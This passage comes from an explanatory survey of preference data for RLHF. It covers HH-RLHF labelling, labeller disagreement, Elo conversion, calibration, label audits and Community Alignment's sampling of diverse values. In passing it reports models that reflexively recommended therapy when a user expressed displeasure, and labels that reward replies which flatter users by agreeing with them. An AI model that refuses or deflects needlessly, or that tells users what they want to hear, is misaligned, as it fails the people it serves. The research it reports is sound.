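In the red-teaming part, workers chose the more harmful reply. To train a harmless model, a developer has to swap the two replies so that the less harmful one becomes the chosen response. In the Bradley–Terry model, the swap reverses the sign of the score gap d. If y1 has probability σ(d) of being picked as more harmful, it has probability 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d) of being the less harmful one.

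If developers forgot the swap, they would train a model to be harmful. Bai and colleagues recall that a sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project produced a version of GPT-2 that wrote fluent text with negative sentiment.

Later descriptions often omit the question workers were originally asked. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, says that workers chose "the more harmless of a pair". That matches the labels after the swap, but during collection workers chose the more harmful reply. Each conversation then continued from that reply, so the later prompts come from dialogues in which the model had already responded harmfully.

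This limited what models could learn from the labels. A flat refusal is usually less harmful than a reply that helps with a crime, so refusing was enough to be preferred. The data contained few examples of better responses, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues found that some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They advised others to continue conversations from the better reply, although workers had sometimes found it confusing to try to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

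A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other. For example, detailed advice on robbing a bank may win a comparison on helpfulness and lose one on harmlessness. Models trained on both kinds of label could learn both standards, but they had to infer from the dialogue which one applied.

### Agreement of 63%

In a check of about 320 held-out samples, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on the better reply about 63% of the time. For the Reddit summaries, labellers and researchers had agreed 73% to 77% of the time. The 63% figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points. The reward model was also several points less accurate on the 320 samples than on the full test set, so they may have been unusually hard.

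If each pair has one better reply and people make mistakes independently, as assumed for the Reddit summaries, 63% agreement means that each person finds the better reply about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the summaries. A reward model that averaged out all the workers' mistakes would then agree with a researcher 75% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, so it may have averaged out some of the mistakes. But people may also disagree because they want different things from an assistant, and averaging cannot remove those disagreements.

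Bai and colleagues selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, not by measuring agreement. They kept people who wrote well and varied their topics, conjecturing that such people would also be better judges. They had tried having workers review one another's choices, but those who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement would have favoured workers who asked easy questions.

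The researchers also didn't expect workers to check facts thoroughly. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Many labellers make this kind of error, so collecting more labels from them would not remove it.

### Scores, Elo points and win fractions

Anthropic reported its comparisons between models in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of D points has an expected win fraction of

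win fraction = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Bradley–Terry model gives a response with a score lead of d the win probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The two are equal when

10^(D/400) = e^d

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives D · ln 10 / 400 = d, and so

D = (400 / ln 10) · d ≈ 174 · d

For a score gap of one point, the odds are e to 1, or 2.718 to 1. The win probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%, and the lead is 174 Elo points. Other gaps convert in the same way:

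| Score gap | Elo points | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 0.85 | 148 | 70% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had earlier fitted Elo scores to about 6,000 comparisons, using the same loss function as for reward models. They equated a 100-point Elo lead with a 64% win rate, which is consistent with the Elo formula. They also randomised which model's reply appeared as "A" to balance out position bias.

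The conversion makes small leads easier to interpret. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's best model to professional writers playing the assistant about 57% of the time, a lead of only 49 Elo points. In the invented example above, dropping the weakest choices raises y1's lead from 70 to 170 Elo points, which shows how much the treatment of weak preferences can matter. Bai and colleagues also discarded uncertain choices when comparing models, so their win fractions and Elo scores describe only comparisons in which workers had a clear enough preference.

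For one pair of responses, the score gap, Elo lead and win probability each determine the other two. But the average score gap over many prompts does not determine the overall win rate. Suppose one model leads by 3 points on half the prompts and trails by 1 point on the other half. Its average lead is 1 point, which would convert to a 73% win rate. But it wins 95% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second, so its actual win rate is 61%, equivalent to a lead of 78 Elo points.

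### Testing the probabilities

A reward model's scores imply probabilities, and held-out labels can test them. For each comparison in the test set, Bai and colleagues computed the gap between the higher and the lower score. They then plotted how often the worker had chosen the higher-scoring reply against the size of the gap, and compared the result with the curve

1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

For example, if the model is well calibrated, workers choose the higher-scoring reply in about 73% of comparisons where the scores differ by 1. The researchers set aside 35% of the data for this test, instead of the usual 5%, to measure these frequencies more reliably.

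Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels followed the curve very closely. Models trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident, meaning that workers chose the higher-scoring reply more often than the scores predicted.

Good calibration does not show that every individual probability is right. Like a win rate, a frequency of 73% can come from pairs that each divide the workers or from pairs on which they all agree. With one label per pair, the plot would look the same in either case. The test also doesn't cover weak preferences, which the researchers had removed from the test data as well. It checks the scores only against these particular workers, who often disagreed with the researchers.

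The test becomes less informative when the scores are higher than those in the data. Training a language model against a reward model pushes it towards replies with very high scores, where there are few labels to constrain the scores. To study this, Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of the data, trained a language model against the first, and scored its replies with the second. At first the two reward models gave similar scores, but after about 150,000 training samples the first gave higher scores than the second. This check could still miss errors that both reward models had learned from their halves of the data.

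Workers' choices between successive versions of the language model gave a more direct test. The reward model's scores, converted into Elo points, substantially overestimated the improvement shown by those choices. Much of the discrepancy came from a change of prompts. During training, each model answered once at the end of a dialogue that other models had produced, whereas in the test it took part in the whole conversation. Another possible cause is that score gaps don't always add up. If A scores 2 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, these scores imply that A will beat C 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expected the true figure to be lower.

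Calibration can also improve when the labels get worse. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random share of the labels in four datasets. If a share f of labels is reversed, a preference probability p becomes

p′ = (1 − f) · p + f · (1 − p)

Reversing 30% of the labels lowers a probability of 90% to 66% and one of 60% to 54%. Both stay above 50%, so a reward model can still pick the right winner, but with much less certainty. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, the same change cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the original reward model had been overconfident.

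### What later audits found in the labels

HH-RLHF is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on about 71,000 of its comparisons and calls it a standard benchmark. Several groups have also examined its labels.

Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than most when labels were reversed, and took this as a sign that many labels were already noisy. They also found that the paired replies in HH-RLHF were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. These findings may be connected, because people often disagree about similar replies even when nobody makes a mistake.

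*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of noise. An automated tool flagged 39% of HH-RLHF's samples as possibly mislabelled, compared with 6% of UltraFeedback's. But each HH-RLHF sample in this count is a single response with its own label, and there are 321,600 of them, about twice the number of comparisons. When pairs are split this way and "chosen" is taken to mean "good", a poor reply that was correctly chosen over a worse one looks mislabelled, so the 39% is not an error rate for the original choices.

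Such winners are common in the harmlessness part. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 conversations that the dataset marks as the more harmless of their pair. The model refused for safety reasons or helpfully explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse. A common training recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues also followed, first teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses and then uses the comparisons. With these data, the first step trains the model to imitate harmful replies too.

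Another concern is that people reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies. They selected conversations where the user made at least one claim. The model Gemini 3 Flash Preview then rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the claim. The table compares the ratings of the chosen and rejected replies. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs with equal ratings.

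| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Difference | More agreeable, equal pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Chosen replies were more agreeable on average in all three datasets, but only slightly in Community Alignment. The difference was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena only because fewer HH-RLHF pairs received equal ratings. When the ratings differed, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in both datasets.

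Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery, and in HH-RLHF the difference in agreement between chosen and rejected replies was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. The figures were 14.2 and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, and 4.1 and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The judge also marked whether a reply had agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply alone did this in 8.8% of pairs and the rejected reply alone in 6.4%, a much smaller difference than for agreement in general.

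Two other model judges also rated the chosen replies more agreeable in every dataset, by 7.1 and 9.2 points for HH-RLHF. On individual pairs, however, any two of the three judges gave the same verdict (first reply more agreeable, second more agreeable, or equal) only 54% to 61% of the time. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to the labellers' tastes alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these human labels, so they did not measure how much flattery a model would learn from a preference of this size.

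## Several labels for the same pair: disagreement and changed answers

A single label is weak evidence about a preference probability. Suppose someone thinks the share of people who prefer response A to response B is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. One label for A should raise their estimate from 50% to 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. The Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF have only one label for most pairs. A few datasets have several labels per pair, which show how often people disagree, and a few studies have asked the same person about the same pair twice.

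### How often labellers disagree

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, with four labels for every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, two of the labels come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Labellers can rate one response as clearly or slightly better, or call the pair a tie. About 26% of the labels are ties.

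NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset records preferences indirectly (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, and two more rated it if those ratings were more than two points apart. If someone gives A a 4 and B a 2, the difference counts as a preference for A.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if labellers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeller thought the first response was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

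A pair can be contested even when nearly everyone agrees. If 90% of people preferred the same response in every pair, and nobody declared a tie, four labels would include some dissent in 34% of pairs:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.34

With 25 labels, the share of contested pairs would be 93%. The share depends heavily on how many labels each pair gets, so 39% doesn't mean that people are evenly divided on two pairs in five.

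The public version of HelpSteer2 shows much less disagreement than the original ratings did. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest together, then removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed too much. Overall, they and their contractor excluded about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions explain part of the rise, but selecting ratings that agree also raises agreement automatically. If there were only two options, any five labels would include three that match, so keeping the three closest would always produce unanimity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they filtered out may reflect personal taste.

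Much of the disagreement between people comparing answers is over whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between one person who called a tie and another who chose an answer. When both people chose an answer, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on the same kind of scale. A dataset that forces a choice turns some of these ties into opposing labels.

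Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more labels per pair for *Artificial Hivemind*. They used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, with ten pairs of responses to each. Twenty-five people compared each pair, giving 12,500 labels for 500 pairs. People often disagreed, and for some pairs the labels were spread almost evenly over all the answer options. The prompts had no single right answer, so these pairs probably divide people more than responses to requests for facts or working code would.

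### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs and listed possible causes of the labellers' disagreement. More than one cause could apply to a pair. The table shows the causes that applied to at least 20% of contested pairs in at least one dataset.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
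| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. For another prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database), the user could have wanted either response. One described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and the question "Now what?"

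Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differing tastes rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the labellers. A difference in length may be the most obvious feature of a pair but not the reason for anyone's choice. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another when they classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset. A careless labeller could also cast a dissenting vote on a pair whose responses differ in length. To tell taste from carelessness, one would need to know whether labellers make the same choice when they see a pair again.

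### What models do with contested pairs

A reward model that reflected these divisions would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority labels. They measured how often a random pair with serious disagreement had a smaller score gap than a random pair without it. The result was 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing, so the score gaps did not indicate which pairs people disagreed about.

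Training on every individual label didn't fix this. The model still couldn't pick out the contested pairs (44%), and on MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, its average predicted probability for that choice fell from 79% to 67%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts an average μ and a spread σ, so it can give two responses similar averages but a larger spread to the one that divides people more. It learns from how many labellers called each response significantly better, slightly better or tied. This model recognised contested pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people chose as well as the ordinary models did. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 65%. These are improvements, but a developer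 using such a model to find divisive pairs would still make many mistakes.

Given the option of a tie, a model judge named a winner about as often in MultiPref's contested pairs (73.8%) as in the pairs where people agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of the others. A single verdict can't express a 60–40 split, so naming the majority's choice isn't an error in itself. The problem is that the judge favours responses that comply with a request over refusals. When people disagreed about which of the two was better, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

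When people disagree about which response is better, a judge that consistently favors one side can distort a ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test scored by a model judge. In 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response five times. A model designed to refuse doubtful requests or ask about unclear ones would therefore lose points for a policy that many people like. The researchers suggest removing such prompts from general tests.

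Jiang and colleagues also found that models matched people less well on contested pairs. They measured disagreement as

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) / all votes

If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, 12 votes for one response, 8 for the other and 5 ties give a disagreement of 1 − 14.5/25, or 42%. The scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges correlated less with people's average preferences on the pairs with the most disagreement, and also on pairs that many people thought similar in quality. Part of this drop is expected from any evaluator, because when the average preferences all lie close to zero, there is less variation to predict and chance differences between labellers account for more of it.

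### The same person, three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time. Strong preferences held in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 59% for slight ones.

The responses in each pair were not hard to tell apart, because the researchers had selected 15 pairs per participant, from about 100, in which the participant's stored memories had substantially changed the response. The prompts were the participants' own questions to ChatGPT, so the participants presumably knew what they wanted.

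The sample is very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% range for the overall figure would be about 57% to 79%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is greater because ten people supplied all the answers. Some of the changed answers may also reflect real changes of mind.

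Still, if a repeat rate of 68% were typical, the agreement rates of 73% to 77% on the Reddit summaries and 63% on Anthropic's dialogues could arise with little or no difference in taste between people. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favoured response 80% of the time repeats their answer 68% of the time, and two people with exactly the same tastes would agree no more often than that.

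### Whether every label expresses a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels express no stable preference. They draw on older survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had answered because someone asked, and may have had no opinion. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a treatment described as having "90% survival" attracts more support than the same treatment described as having "10% mortality".

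Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable answers by their source. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no preference. A "constructed preference" reflects real considerations, but the person weighs them differently on different occasions. A "measurement artifact" comes from a confusing task or careless reading. They also allow for genuine preferences that a person has not fully settled. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and expect unstable answers mainly in judgements about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

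Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants talked with 21 language models about subjects of their choice, often controversial ones. They saw up to four responses to their opening message and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

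Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference.

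These 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. But PRISM participants rated responses side by side, so someone might rate the same greeting higher when the alternatives were worse.

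Ghafouri and colleagues' other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts to be the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

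Those two requests may not have been equivalent. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, so people as a group considered one more harmful. The wording could have affected their judgements, but they could also have noticed a difference in content. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in meaning.

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix reports changes for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, when only the more consistent half of raters vote, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half do. The 18.6% may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It is higher for people whose ratings vary more among prompts on the same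 theme, compared with their ratings in general. But PluriHarms includes prompts with different levels of harm by design, so a careful rater's ratings should vary.

None of this evidence concerns paired choices. PRISM participants rated responses on a slider, and PluriHarms participants rated prompts without seeing any responses. Ratings can change while a preference stays the same. Someone might rate A and B 87 and 60 on Monday, then 54 and 30 on Thursday, using the scale very differently but preferring A both times. A change of only two points can also reverse the order of two responses with close ratings. Kirk and colleagues expected a slider to produce more noise within each person than a simple choice, but accepted this to record the strength of preferences. The 75 repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are a small sample, but they are more direct evidence about pairs.

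The main reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that choices don't have to be stable to be useful. If someone picks A on 75% of occasions, a model can treat this as a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score gap of 1.1. Thurstone built his method for observers who change their answers, and Christiano and colleagues' reward model allowed for answers given at random. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they answer that the same 75% could also come from people who have no preference, or from a reaction to something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the question. A model fitted to the choices alone can't distinguish these cases.

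Labels chosen at random tend to pull the result toward an even split. Suppose 60 of 100 labels come from people with a preference, who favour A by 50 to 10, and the other 40 come from people who choose at random and split 20 to 20. A still wins, but with 70% of the labels instead of the 83% it has among people with a preference. A shared reaction to an irrelevant feature is more serious because it can change the winner. Shuffling the responses deals with the effect of their order, but there is no equally simple remedy for the effects of the question's wording or the form in which people receive the responses.

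In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of responses from PRISM and had about nine people rate each pair as text and about nine others rate it as speech. The two groups favoured the same response in only 53 of the pairs. Agreement was higher among pairs with a clear gap in ratings, so many of the mismatches involved responses that people rated almost equally.

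Having annotators repeat some comparisons would show how stable a dataset's labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each person's work, with at least 20 other items in between. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. Ghafouri and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting labels on this basis would produce better reward models.

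### Majority labels, soft labels and named labellers

When a pair has several labels, whoever prepares the data has to decide what to keep. MultiPref's official label is the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and each labeller is a random member of the population. A single label favours A 70% of the time. The majority of three favours A if all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

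The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Share of people who prefer A | One label favours A | Majority of 3 favours A | Majority of 25 favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting is a good way to find the more popular response, but it obscures the size of the majority. With 25 labellers, a preference shared by 70% of people produces almost the same majority labels as one shared by 90%. For the 70% preference, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such labels would put the probability at 98% and the score gap at about 4, when the gap that matches the population is 0.85. Discarding the minority's votes does no harm if the 30% were mistaken about a question with one right answer, but if they wanted a shorter answer, it removes the evidence that some people prefer one.

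A soft label records the share of labellers who chose A, such as 0.72 when 18 of 25 did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. With few labellers, a soft label is a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer A. Four labels can give only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and when 70% of people prefer A, all four labels favour A 24% of the time.

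Keeping the individual labels as separate records preserves the same split. For a pair with three labels for A and one for B, the total Bradley–Terry loss is

−3 · log p − log(1 − p) = 4 · [−0.75 · log p − 0.25 · log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability that A is preferred. The right-hand side is the loss for a soft label of 0.75, counted four times. Both are lowest when p is 75%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested this on data with a full distribution of labels for every example. Training on soft labels and training on individual labels drawn from the distribution both gave a calibration error of 0.019, while training on majority labels gave 0.082. When only a few labels were available for each example, individual labels worked better than soft ones.

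Single labels can therefore be enough to learn probabilities if there are many similar pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained model judges to predict probabilities from one label per pair. They scored predictions with rules such as the squared error, (p − ℓ)², where ℓ is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it doesn't. If 70% of labels favour A, always predicting 1 gives an average error of 0.30, while predicting 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. Training on single labels therefore pushes the judge towards 70% on average, whereas training on majority labels would push it towards 78% or 98%. To check the judges' predictions, Li and colleagues still needed pairs with several labels, so they collected ten for each of 1,000 prompts.

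Neither soft labels nor anonymous individual labels show whether the same people disagree with the majority each time. Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer response in each of two pairs. If the same 30% prefer the shorter response both times, a developer could offer them a more concise model. If the two choices are unrelated, only 9% of people prefer the shorter response in both pairs. Both soft labels are 0.7 in either case. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must have judged several pairs. In MultiPref, 227 labellers gave an average of 184 labels each.

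PRISM links each participant's anonymous identifier to a survey about their background and values. This lets Kirk and colleagues ask how many people a single model would satisfy. In their US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown. Which model was most popular also depended on which people they asked, and sampling from several countries only partly solves this problem. Averaging over people with different rankings can even produce a cycle in which every response loses to some other response.

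Identifying labellers doesn't make their individual answers reliable. In Broukhim and colleagues' text ratings, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that only differences between the responses affect the ratings. For the average of k people, a standard formula gives

reliability = k · 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) · 0.24)

Reliability is 0.49 when averaging over three people and 0.74 when averaging over nine. Broukhim and colleagues call it poor for one rater, moderate for three or four, and close to good for nine. Averaging over nine people gives a steadier estimate of what the group likes, but a developer who wants to know what one person likes has to ask that person more questions.

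## Community Alignment: how the choice of candidate responses limits what labels can show

Extra labels for a pair of responses show more precisely how people divide over them, but can't reveal a preference for a response that was never generated. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and both candidate responses say that healing takes time. Someone who would rather hear about the support of their faith still has to pick one, so the label records a choice between two secular replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to explain why they built Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. Before collecting it, they compared the answers people want with the answers models usually give.

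### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for this first study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short responses to each.

One response was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model. For the other three, the researchers asked the same model to express different values and selected from the results. Seventy percent of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress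 autonomy and tolerance. The three responses represented the two ends of a dimension and a balanced position.

Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response counts as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on a dimension is the average of these values over their choices. Someone who picked two traditional responses, one balanced and one secular-rational scores (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4, or 0.375.

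Twenty-one models then wrote their own answers to the same prompts. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and placed it on the same scale. People's scores centred on the balanced position in all five countries but varied widely. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Their French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way less strongly, while some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

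Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% scored lower than every model on at least one dimension.

Each person's score rests on few choices, so the 41% doesn't show that the other 59% have settled tastes that models ignore. A US participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven for each if they were evenly split. The main analysis leaves out choices of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so about three choices per dimension remain. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, 37% of people would still have landed on the traditional side and 37% on the secular-rational side. About 40% would have scored 0.5 or more on both dimensions, so random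 choices would nearly reproduce the 41% if the lowest model scores were near 0.5.

Leaving out the default response also removes many choices that favoured the models' usual style. The share of choices that went to the default ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. The researchers excluded it because it was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave people two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

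The study still shows that models rarely wrote traditional responses unprompted, even though people picked them about as often as secular-rational ones among the choices that counted.

### Why four samples often give one kind of answer

Most preference datasets draw their candidates independently, from one model or several. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability q, the chance of at least one in four independent samples is

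coverage = 1 − (1 − q)⁴

Averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If q were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4% for traditional values and 8.5% for survival values, and reaching 60% coverage of traditional values would take 23 samples. If a model always gave traditional answers to some prompts and never to others, extra samples would not increase coverage.

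Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because it changes the wording of responses more than the values they express. When Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A labeller who wanted a push to get back to work could hardly express that preference by choosing among these replies.

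The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes similar responses less likely in the same set. They ask a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one go. The model writes each response with the earlier ones in view, so the probability of the set is

p(y1 | x) · p(y2 | x, y1) · p(y3 | x, y1, y2) · p(y4 | x, y1, y2, y3)

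If the responses were sampled independently, each factor would depend only on the prompt x. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now offered to chat, offered to talk about the unfinished task, suggested working on it for just five minutes, and reminded the user that life isn't all about productivity.

Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. The exact figures depend on the model judge. On the hand-labelled responses from the survey, it was right 80–84% of the time about traditional values and 88–91% about survival values. Those responses were short and deliberately different, so ordinary answers may be harder to classify. If the judge misclassified 4% of secular answers as traditional, measured coverage would be 15% even for a model that never wrote a traditional answer. However, a constant error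 of that size could not explain the rise to 60%.

Other projects select candidates for contrast. *PLURAL* (2026) turns people's answers to a values survey into synthetic preferred and dispreferred responses, generating five triples at once to vary the scenarios. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments instead of model output, selecting comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone and rejecting any that are too similar to one already selected.

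### What training could learn from each set

A simple reward model shows why missing candidates matter. Suppose it scores a response as a times its level of detail plus b times its religious content. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the score difference:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) = a · (difference in detail) + b · (difference in religious content)

If the two responses in every pair have the same religious content, the second term is always zero, and every value of b fits the labels equally well, however many labels there are. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for scores that are weighted sums of features, showing that more data reduces the error only for the kinds of difference that the compared responses contain. They suggest choosing new pairs that differ in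 ways earlier comparisons covered poorly.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the effect on trained models with prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. They compared three sources of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers trained models on these choices, and the judge compared the results with the models before training. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct after it had learned to imitate the chosen responses and then trained with DPO:

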